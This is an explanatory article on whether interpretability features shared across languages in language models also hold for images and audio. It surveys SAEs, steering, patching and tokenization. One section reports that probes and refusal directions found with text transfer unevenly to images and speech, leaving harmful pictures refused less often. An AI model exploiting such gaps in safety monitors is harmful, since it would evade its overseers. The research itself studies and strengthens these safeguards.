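# Whether shared features across languages extend to images and audio

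## What a shared feature is and how text, images and sound enter a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Researchers can identify patterns in these numbers that stand for recognisable things, such as a famous bridge or a bug in code. In models that handle several languages, many of these patterns are the same whichever language the text is in. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found much the same core patterns each time. Many current models also accept pictures and sound. Whether the patterns carry over to those inputs is a separate question, and people who answer it often mean different things by "carry over".

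### Layers, activations and features

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Both steps read the current vector at a position and add their result to it, so each position keeps a running total from the first layer to the last. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers call this total the residual stream. Its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a score for every possible next token.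 Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) examines, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that stands for one recognisable property or concept. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, where moving the point one way makes the content more French and moving it another way makes it more about dogs. The further the activation extends along a direction, the more active the feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set out the two assumptions behind this picture in *Scaling Monosemanticity*: that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. This would explain why a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated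 things. Both assumptions are hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". That matters when comparing inputs, because a broad feature ("animal") will look shared more easily than a narrow one ("grey dog seen from above").

The usual tool for finding features without choosing them in advance is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. For an activation vector x it computes

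x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature on this token. Training pushes down the error of the rewriting and, at the same time, the total of the strengths. The penalty on strengths drives most of them to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and in other languages. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone.

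An SAE finds only some of a model's features. Those three SAEs accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the remainder may well contain features too. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training data. Nothing in text-only training would lead an SAE to learn a direction used only for images, so *Line of Sight* (2025) trains SAEs on a mixture of text and image tokens.

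A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use a quicker method. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) collected 100 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect ("a person is happy", "a person is sad") and averaged the difference between the activations in each pair. For pictures, they made both versions in a pair by editing the same image, then averaged the differences in the same way.

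Finding a direction that accompanies a concept doesn't show that the direction affects the model's output, so researchers test this by intervening on it. Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, so the activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude normally ended the second line of a couplet with "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers added the concept "green" just before that line began, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Ablation does the opposite, removing the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

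Patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with one from another run or layer to find out what it does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest running a model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried information about the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. An activation is sufficient for an answer if patching it restores the answer, and necessary if patching it breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

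### How a photograph, a sentence and a voice become vectors

A photograph shows a grey dog asleep on a red sofa. It has an English caption, "A grey dog asleep on a red sofa", and a French translation, "Un chien gris endormi sur un canapé rouge". In a recording, someone reads the English caption aloud.

The model splits each of the two captions into tokens and looks up a learned vector for every token. It cuts the photograph into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector from the colour values in each one. For the recording, software first measures the sound's energy at each pitch over time, and the model then computes a vector for each short stretch. An encoder, a network specialised for pictures or for sound, usually does much of this image and audio processing. The smaller models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, use an image encoder with a patch size of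 16 and an audio encoder that takes sound in chunks of 40 milliseconds.

After these steps, all the inputs have the same form. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for text, sound and video, processes all its inputs in a single sequence. The main network can therefore process a vector from the picture of the sofa with the same layers as the vector for the word "sofa". The common format makes shared features possible but does not guarantee them, because the network may handle the two vectors quite differently.

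How developers build a model affects how likely it is to share features across text, images and sound. An adapter model joins a separately trained image or audio encoder to a language model through a small trained connector, an arrangement that *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls late fusion. In a jointly trained model, which *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) would count as "native", the main network learns from text and other modalities (kinds of input, such as images or speech) together from the start.

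### Four meanings of "shared"

A shared feature is a single feature that activates for the same content in two languages or two modalities. Papers and press releases use "shared" more loosely, for at least four claims of increasing strength.

| Claim | What it asserts about the photograph and its caption |
|---|---|
| Like arrangement | Concepts stand in similar relations to one another. If the caption lies closer to one about a sleeping cat than to one about a parked car, the same holds for the photographs. |
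| Common directions | The same direction becomes active for the dog in the photograph and for the word "dog". |
| Common work | That direction has the same effect on the model's answers whichever input activated it. |
| Full coverage | Everything the model represents about the photograph has a counterpart in what it represents about the caption, and the other way round. |

Two sets of representations can arrange concepts in the same way without using the same directions. For example, a model trained only on photographs and another trained only on text might both place dogs near cats and far from cars. The two models have no axes in common, so their directions for "dog" can't be compared until someone fits a mapping between them. The same can happen inside a single model if it uses one set of directions for pictures and another for text. If a street plan were printed twice on one sheet, with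 the second copy turned by ninety degrees, the distances would be the same in both copies but each street would run in a different direction from its copy.

Image and text activations can share directions even when they sit far apart. For example, the step from "dog" to "cat" may point the same way in both. Zeng and colleagues studied three models that generate both text and images. The two kinds of activation were clearly separated, but for many concepts the direction found with text was similar to the one found with images.

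A direction shared by two modalities may affect the model's output differently in each, or not at all. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, and measured how strongly the model tended to refuse. At layer 8 the direction separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, yet ablating it there lowered the refusal score by only 0.10, while ablation at layer 16 lowered it by 7.10. Ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together had a large effect, so the early ones may matter more in combination than singly. Still, reading a concept from an activation is weaker evidence that the model uses it than changing an answer by altering the activation. Similarly, a "dog" direction could be active for both a photograph and its caption, while only its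 activation on the caption affects the answer to "What animal is this?" The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that two modalities can share a semantic label even when the directions or their causal roles differ.

"Work" here means the effect on the output, and different components can produce the same effect. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the components that three models rely on when a task such as counting objects is presented as a picture or as a list of words. On average, only 18 per cent of the components were common to both. Even so, the parts that processed the question in each format could replace each other with little loss.

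Full coverage requires much more. Suppose the model uses the same features for "dog", "red" and "asleep" in the photograph and the caption, with the same effects on its answers. The photograph still contains the exact shade of the fur, the creases in the cushion and the angle of one ear. A longer caption could add some of these details, but others may be impossible to put into words at any length. The recording repeats the caption word for word and adds a voice, a pace and perhaps a yawn. The French caption also differs from the English one, since "chien" and "canapé" have a grammatical gender that the English nouns lack, but this difference is far smaller.

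Whether a feature is shared can also vary by concept within one model. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, directions for happy and sad kept an average of 95 per cent of their steering effect when moved from text to images or the reverse, while the direction for left and right mostly failed to transfer. A model could therefore have a shared feature for "asleep" in the photograph and the caption, but not for which end of the sofa the dog is on.

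### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers and researchers have begun to use features for safety, and they usually find them with text, where labelled examples are plentiful. One example is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags, say, a request for help with a cyberattack. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now runs on its public Gemini models, but the researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A photograph arguably differs more from a short text prompt than a long prompt does.

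*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested on images a direction associated with refusal that had been found using text alone. Strengthening this direction made three models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers. But at one layer of Google's Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4 per cent of the safe pictures as well. The activations for all pictures leaned towards refusal, whatever the pictures showed, so even a photograph of a sleeping dog could be refused. Subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images largely removed the problem.

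Speech looks easier, because Foo and Lee found that ablating a direction derived from text while Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken requests had 99 per cent of the effect of ablating the one derived from speech. But their clips were synthetic readings of written prompts, and the model may in effect have transcribed them first, so the result is better evidence about the words of a request than about its tone.

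In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the least reassuring evidence, which concerns how models refuse. They looked for neurons that refusals depend on in ten models that accept images and text. They found 48 to 130 per model with harmful text, but at most nine with harmful images. They also showed the models pictures of harmful activities with a neutral request to list the steps involved. Refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 per cent across the models, compared with 61 to 100 per cent when the picture contained harmful text instead.

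## Establish what has been shown for languages

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives two kinds of evidence that languages share features inside the model. The researchers traced a single question through the model in three languages, and they counted how many features paragraphs share with their translations. Other groups have trained models on different mixtures of languages and disagree about how much English dominates inside a model.

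### One question in three languages

The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the next word. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features detected the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in French text, and made a word in that language more likely. The three computations were similar but not identical. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

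They then changed the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the output language, one at a time. To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and added features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question, even when that was French or Chinese. To change the operand, they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. To change the output language, they replaced the early-layer features that register the prompt's language, and the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

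These swaps are evidence that the languages share some computation, because features found in English changed answers in Chinese. However, the researchers had to amplify the synonym features well beyond their normal strength. They used six times that strength, and the answer switched at about four times, with a similar threshold in all three languages. A feature that needs so much amplification probably carries only part of the signal. The tracing method also can't follow changes in attention patterns, which the step from "opposite" to "large" partly depends on.

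### Counting shared features in whole paragraphs

One question about one adjective can't show how common sharing is. The researchers therefore collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For each layer and each pair of languages they computed

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

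Suppose that, at one layer, an English paragraph activates 200 features, its French translation activates 180, and both paragraphs activate 120 of the same features. Adding 200 and 180 counts the shared features twice, so the number of distinct features is 380 − 120 = 260, and the overlap is 120/260 ≈ 0.46.

This number means little without a baseline, because any two paragraphs activate some of the same features, such as those for commas. Suppose the English paragraph and an unrelated French one, with the same totals, have 60 features in common. Their overlap is 60/320 = 0.19, and the rise from 0.19 to 0.46 is the evidence that the model represents the common content in a common way. If unrelated paragraphs scored 0.40, a score of 0.46 would show very little. (These figures are invented.)

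In the real measurements, overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, probably because the first layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers turn the result back into tokens of a particular language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. The languages in each pair use different scripts, so similar spelling can't explain it.

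Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the score rises with the length of the text. A longer passage may simply give stray features more chances to appear in both versions, or the model may build up a fuller representation of the content as it processes the text. To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the overlap for first sentences with the overlap for last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in translated paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. Both results favour the second explanation, though they present them as preliminary. It would still be unwise to compare scores for texts of very different lengths.

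The score also gives every feature the same weight. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the most consistently shared features in five models working through problems. Many of these features marked the structure of the text, such as the punctuation that closes an answer or the verb that introduces it. A baseline of unrelated paragraphs corrects for such features only if the paragraphs have the same format.

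*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language such as Hindi in Latin letters activates a largely different set of language-associated features. Some apparent differences between languages may therefore be differences between writing systems.

### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Models might share features across languages only because they are trained mostly on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and one further model was trained without English. To find features, they used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of the MLPs in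 their own layer and later ones.

They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) ÷ log 5

Here p₁ is the proportion of the passages where the feature is active that are in the first language, and so on for the other languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

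In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the end, whatever the mixture. The model that had seen no English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so multilingual features can form without English. However, the score records only which languages a feature is active in and ignores what the feature responds to, so a feature for commas would score very high. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual predictions and again found clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers.

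The pattern was missing from their four-layer models, where all layers scored about the same. The researchers suggest that it appears only above a minimum model size, but the four-layer models also learned from simpler text, which may have contributed to its absence. The 12-layer models, at about 178 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), are also tiny by current standards, but features from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a similar profile.

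In the last layers, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. When the researchers switched these off and added the equivalents for another language, the answer in that second language rose sharply in the model's ranking, though making it the top answer usually took further changes. The software that splits text into tokens often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble before they could do much else.

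Sharing also depends on the task. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the components that models use in English and Chinese. Their first task works almost identically in both languages. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured how often each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, made a large contribution in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. The correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and a past-tense task, both in English. The heads also had the same roles in both languages. Some detected the repeated name, others reduced attention to it, and others copied the remaining name.

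Zhang and colleagues then found nearly the same procedure in two separate models, one trained only on English and one only on Chinese. Two systems can therefore solve a task in the same way without sharing any features, so finding the same procedure for text and images would not by itself show that the two share features.

The past-tense task gave a different result. English changes "walk" to "walked", while the Chinese verb keeps the same form. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model strong in both languages, the same group of attention heads supplied the verb in English and Chinese, and removing it reduced performance in both. Removing the MLPs in the last few layers, however, cut the proportion of English prompts with the correct verb as top answer from 58 to 18 per cent, but the Chinese figure only from 25 to 24. The low initial Chinese score makes it a weak control. Still, the results suggest that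 the model uses shared components for the parts of the task that the languages have in common and separate components for the rest.

### Do models think in English?

Even in Haiku, English had a special position. The features for largeness were linked more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on additional features specific to each language. Researchers disagree about what this kind of preference means.

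Much of the dispute rests on the logit lens, which computes next-word scores from an earlier layer's vectors, as if the model had stopped there. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama 2, whose training data were 89.7 per cent English. When they asked for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur", the middle layers produced "flower". In the largest version, with 80 layers, neither language stood out in the first 40 layers, the English word led from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word led in the last ten.

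Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating into English and then out again. They found that most of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that have little bearing on the next word and that the logit lens can't read. They suggest that the concepts lie nearer to English words than to others because English dominated training.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, go further and conclude that models make key decisions in an English-centred space. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent appeared for 41 per cent of words in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71 per cent in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often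 appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" seldom did in Aya and Llama 3.1.

Schut and colleagues' second experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed the models' output. They steered models towards a topic, such as animals, with directions computed from examples in various languages. Directions from English worked best, even better than directions from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues reason that if the space were neutral between languages, all the directions should have worked about equally well. But English examples may simply give cleaner estimates of a concept in a model trained on far more English. Directions for the same concept in different languages were also fairly similar, apart from a component that depended on the language.

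Work from 2026 mostly supports the intermediate view, that features are shared but biased towards English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) applied the logit lens to translations in which word order changes. German places "red" before "apple", as English does, but French places it after. When Llama 3 translated the phrase from German to French, its middle layers produced the English word "apple" first. An English translation would have started with "red", so the model was already using French word order while its vectors were still closest to an English word. The middle layers of mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mixture of languages, produced no English words. mGPT is also much smaller than Llama 3, so the training mixture may not fully explain the difference.

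Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used patching instead. For example, they take a model translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French and overwrite some activations with an average taken from translations of "mill" between other languages. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the inserted activations carried the concept without determining the output language. They tested this at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM, a model built mainly for European languages, and the method worked from early on. For output in Chinese or Russian, activations taken from English alone did no better than an average over other languages, and sometimes did worse. This counts against the idea that everything passes through English, although the average may also have benefited from having less noise.

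The accuracy score can be misleading because patching can raise it by resolving ambiguous words. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching changed the translation from "avocado" to the expected "attorney" only because the average contained the meaning that the other languages shared. The study covers only nouns, and patching brought smaller gains for output in languages with less training data.

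*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked how answers to math problems formed inside models before the written reasoning was complete. The process was similar across 11 languages and broadly resembled the one in English, but there was less sign of it in languages with little training data. In *Double Trouble* (2026), models that learned a second language placed English concepts differently from English-only models in all 32 comparisons, and by more than English-only models differed from one another. So a second language can change how a model represents English, which suggests that English is not a fixed base for the others.

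### Why sharing would arise

The usual explanation for shared features is that a network has limited capacity, and learning everything about dogs once for "dog" and again for "chien" would waste it. A single feature, with some language-specific processing before and after it, uses less capacity. It also means that whatever the model learns about dogs from English text helps with French.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for signs of this by following BLOOM-560M through training. After 1,000 steps, a simple classifier could identify a text's language well from any layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy had dropped to 57 per cent in the first layer, and it dipped again in the middle layers before recovering towards the last ones. Over the same period, the neurons that responded to a concept in one language increasingly matched those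 that responded to it in others. When the researchers activated neurons they had identified for a concept using Spanish text, the model wrote English text about that concept. Economy predicts these results, but they don't prove that limited capacity was the cause.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. One network handles both inputs, and it gains by not treating them separately.
2. The inputs have nearly the same content.
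3. They call for the same continuation.
4. The training data reveal which items correspond.

The same layers of a model process the captions "A grey dog asleep on a red sofa" and "Un chien gris endormi sur un canapé rouge". Both describe the same scene, and the next sentence in either language might be about the dog waking up. "Chien" also tends to occur near the French words for "bark" and "lead", much as "dog" occurs near the English ones, so the data contain clues that the two words match even without translations.

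Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, removed some of these conditions. They trained small models on the New Testament in English and in "Fake-English", an exact copy in which every token has a different code. The two versions have identical grammar and meaning but no words in common. Dufter and Schütze then measured how well the models' vectors matched words and sentences with their copies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

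| Change to the set-up | Matching score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Much larger network | 0.58 |
| Fewer common elements, such as the codes for word position | 0.12 |
| Larger network and fewer common elements | 0.00 |
| Fake-English with its word order reversed | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for each language | 0.25 |

Enlarging the network alone weakened the match between the languages modestly. Enlarging it and also removing shared elements eliminated the match, even though the model still learned both languages, which fits the idea that a model with spare capacity can treat languages separately. Reversing the word order reduced the match just as much, although every sentence kept its content. Shared meaning is evidently not enough if the model can't discover which items correspond. Without parallel passages, the languages still matched somewhat, but much less. These were very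 small models trained on a very small text, so the scores don't carry over directly to modern systems.

Models can also fail to share features between ordinary languages. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) examined, in a controlled setting, why models sometimes get a fact right in one language and wrong in another. The models had formed separate representations of the fact for each language. This happened when the language of a text was easy to detect and helped to predict the text's content. The separation began very early in training. A network can tell a photograph from a sentence at least as easily as it can tell two languages apart.

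We cannot assume that any of the four premises holds for images and audio. Comparing the inputs tests whether they have nearly the same content and call for the same continuation. Whether one network learns from both kinds of input depends on how developers build the model. The training data determine how much the model can learn about which parts of a picture or recording correspond to which words.

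## Compare word tokens, image patches and sound frames

An English caption and its French translation both reach a model as strings of symbols from a finite list. A photograph is a grid of colour values and a recording is a series of air-pressure readings, and neither comes divided into units that stand for anything. This difference is a partly valid objection to extending the finding about languages to images and audio, because a network can learn to match one set of symbols with another, but nothing in a pixel corresponds to a word. The steps that turn each input into a vector show where the objection is right and where it is wrong.

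### From input to vector

A tokenizer replaces each piece of the caption with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "A grey dog asleep on a red sofa" has eight words and becomes roughly eight to twelve tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The model stores an embedding table E with one row for every vocabulary entry. If "dog" were entry 5,000 (an invented number), its vector would be

e = E[5000]

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a language model's only "sensory" input is a sequence of integers. The integers for "dog" and "chien" are arbitrary and unrelated, so everything that connects the two words comes from training.

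A patch needs no table. Kesen, Lotz and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models*, use patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In a colour image every pixel has three values, so such a patch is a list x of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and the model multiplies the list by a learned matrix:

p = Wx + b

In most models that answer questions about photographs, an image encoder then mixes information between patches, and a connector converts the results into vectors of the length the language model uses. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examined PaliGemma-3B, which turns a 448 × 448 pixel image into 1,024 vectors, about a hundred times as many as the caption requires.

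Sound takes an extra step, which commonly means cutting the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measuring the energy in each of 80 bands of pitch. This produces a spectrogram, a table with time along one side and pitch along the other. Each column, or frame, is a list of 80 numbers, which the model projects with learned weights much as it does a patch. An encoder usually merges neighbouring frames as well. A three-second reading of the caption has about 300 frames, which would become 75 vectors at Gemma 4's rate of one per 40 milliseconds.

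By the first layer of the main network, a word is a list of real numbers, just like an image patch or a sound frame. Text still differs because its vectors come from a fixed set, with one for each vocabulary entry, while a patch's vector can fall anywhere in the space.

### What a patch lacks

The grid of patches doesn't follow the outlines of objects in the picture. One square may hold the tip of the dog's ear and part of a cushion, and another only red cloth. Text tokens can be fragments too, but the model can usually reassemble a word from two or three neighbours. If the dog fills a fifth of the photograph, it covers about 200 of PaliGemma's 1,024 positions, so no single position corresponds to the token "dog". Researchers have to average over positions or count a feature as active if it appears anywhere. With the second method, stray features have far more chances to appear in a photograph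 than in a caption, so a baseline of unrelated pictures is even more important than the equivalent baseline for translations.

A patch also has no vocabulary entry to compare it with. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in 15 models by finding the five words closest to a patch's vector and having GPT-5 judge whether any fitted that part of the picture. They found a fitting word for 32 per cent of patches when they took words from the embedding table, and for 24 per cent when they used the logit lens. The share rose to 68 per cent when they used words in context, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", with the vectors these words have after the model has processed the caption. Even at the input, patch vectors tended to be closest to word vectors from the middle layers.

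Shanbhag and colleagues found a similar mismatch in PaliGemma. The nearest neighbours of a word's table entry were mostly variants of its spelling, while the nearest neighbours of a patch showed related things. But the patch had already passed through an entire image encoder, and the word had only been looked up in a table, so a poor match at the input layer is weak evidence that words and patches have no features in common.

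### Discrete codes for images and sound

Some developers do give images a vocabulary. An image tokenizer encodes each region of a picture as a vector z and replaces it with the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors c₁, c₂ and so on:

code = the j for which ‖z − cⱼ‖ is smallest

The photograph becomes a series of whole numbers, and the main network looks up a vector for each, as it does for words. In Chameleon, a model for text and images, these numbers come from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Audio codecs turn sound into codes in much the same way.

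These codes are formatted like words but otherwise have little in common with them. The tokenizer is trained to produce codes from which it can rebuild the picture, regardless of what the picture shows. The same code might represent reddish cloth on a sofa, a curtain or a coat, and the same dog could get different codes under different lighting.

*Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) compared the codes from five image tokenizers with words. Almost every code appeared within the first 100 images, whereas texts keep introducing new words, though at a slowing rate. A compression method that gives frequent items shorter labels shortened the text by 35 per cent but the image codes by only 3 per cent, because the codes have no small core of very common items like "the" and "of". The codes were better at predicting which parts of objects an image contained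 than which whole objects, but even the best tokenizer's codes identified the part only 7 per cent of the time. Low figures were to be expected, because the object and part labels applied to entire images and not to single regions.

*Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) likewise found that audio codes compress less well than words. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites image codes whose frequencies do resemble those of words. That resemblance wouldn't make the codes symbols either, because a code can be as common as the word "dog" without referring to anything.

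Discrete inputs aren't enough for features to be shared, and they aren't necessary either. Pixel language models have no vocabulary and take in text only as images. Kesen, Lotz and colleagues trained one on pictures of English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese text, each in a different script. They hid a quarter of the patches and had the model reconstruct the missing pixels. The early layers mainly encoded the text's appearance, while deeper layers placed sentences with the same meaning close together, at least for some of the languages.

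Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, extended this to 16 languages. They tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of its translation or to that of a sentence with a different meaning. In the smaller models, the score on this test rose with depth and peaked in the last layer. The score fell as the researchers added languages, so the alignment has limits, but continuous input doesn't prevent alignment. However, the sentences compared were all pictures of text. A photograph and its caption differ in more than format, so these results may not extend to them.

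### Separating format from content

The photograph and the typed caption differ both in format (patches or text tokens) and in whether they depict a scene or describe it. Two more inputs separate these differences.

| | Arrives as text tokens | Arrives as image patches |
|---|---|---|
| **Describes the dog in words** | The typed caption | A picture of the printed caption |
| **Depicts the dog** | A drawing made of text characters or code | The photograph |

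If format were the obstacle to sharing features, the drawing made of text could share features with the caption, but the picture of the printed caption could not. We would expect the opposite if the obstacle were content.

### Drawings made of text

ASCII art builds pictures out of keyboard characters. SVG code describes a picture as a list of shapes, such as a black circle of radius 5 at a certain point. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar of Anthropic studied both in the October 2025 instalment of *Circuits Updates*, a series of short research notes.

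Researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in two forms, deleted any comments that might identify a part of the face, and recorded which features were active in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both forms and on prose about eyes in several languages.

The feature depended heavily on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it. In the ASCII face, it activated only when there was an underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two @ signs. In the SVG face, the eyes had to come after the circle that forms the head. When the researchers moved the eyes to the top of the file, the feature stopped activating, even though the rest of the face was complete. Haiku processes tokens in order, so nothing it had processed by then indicated that the circles belonged to a face.

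A more detailed SVG dog gave similar results in the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Features for eyes, mouth and nose were active on the matching parts of both the dog and the ASCII face. Changing a shape's colour or radius made little difference, but changing its place in the code mattered. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose below the eyes in the file. The eye feature was also partly active on the ears and nose, and when the researchers moved the mouth's curves away from the eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar.

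Tarng and colleagues then tested whether such features also affect what the model draws. They gave Sonnet 4.5 unlabelled SVG code for a smiley and asked for a similar drawing. Without steering, the model drew another smile. When they steered against a feature that promotes "smile" as the next word, which they had found using ordinary sentences, it drew a frown. At about half the steering strength, it drew a straight mouth. Steering against the same feature also turned the ASCII smile into a frown, and steering towards a "cat" feature gave the SVG face ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that promote a word worked better for steering drawings than features that respond to the word in the input.

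The study shows that visual content can share features with prose, where "visual" means that the meaning lies in how shapes are arranged. Text tokens can evidently carry a lot of spatial information. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line, and that altering this count changes where it breaks the line. But the drawings can't show that pixels would activate the same features, because every input was made of ordinary text tokens. The model has probably also seen a lot of drawing code with comments such as "left eye", so it could have learned the connection from text alone. The results are also preliminary, because the study used only a handful of drawings of concrete things and reported no success rates.

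### Text turned into pictures

Several groups have tested the opposite case by giving models the same questions as typed text and as images of that text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and added a third version that was part text and part image. Among questions that a model could transcribe without a mistake, it gave the same answer to all three versions between 7 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The lowest figures come from weak models that often guess, but most of the strong ones also did slightly better with typed text. On a test of general knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90 per cent with typed questions and 85 per cent with images.

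An accuracy gap of this kind doesn't show that the model lacks shared features, because it may respond differently to images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94 per cent of a set of school math problems when they were typed but only 31 per cent when they were images. Its answers averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for images, so it was skipping the working. After brief training to answer the images with its own solutions to the typed problems, it scored 93 per cent on images. The model could probably already use what it read in images but had learned to answer them briefly, since so little training is unlikely to have built a new understanding of arithmetic in pictures.

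The appearance of the text can also affect accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and that handwriting gave the lowest accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues saw almost no effect, even though one of their three fonts was cursive, so the effect may depend on the fonts and models. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), large or standard lettering nearly eliminated the accuracy gap. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested answered questions about scientific articles better from images of the original pages than from the extracted text.

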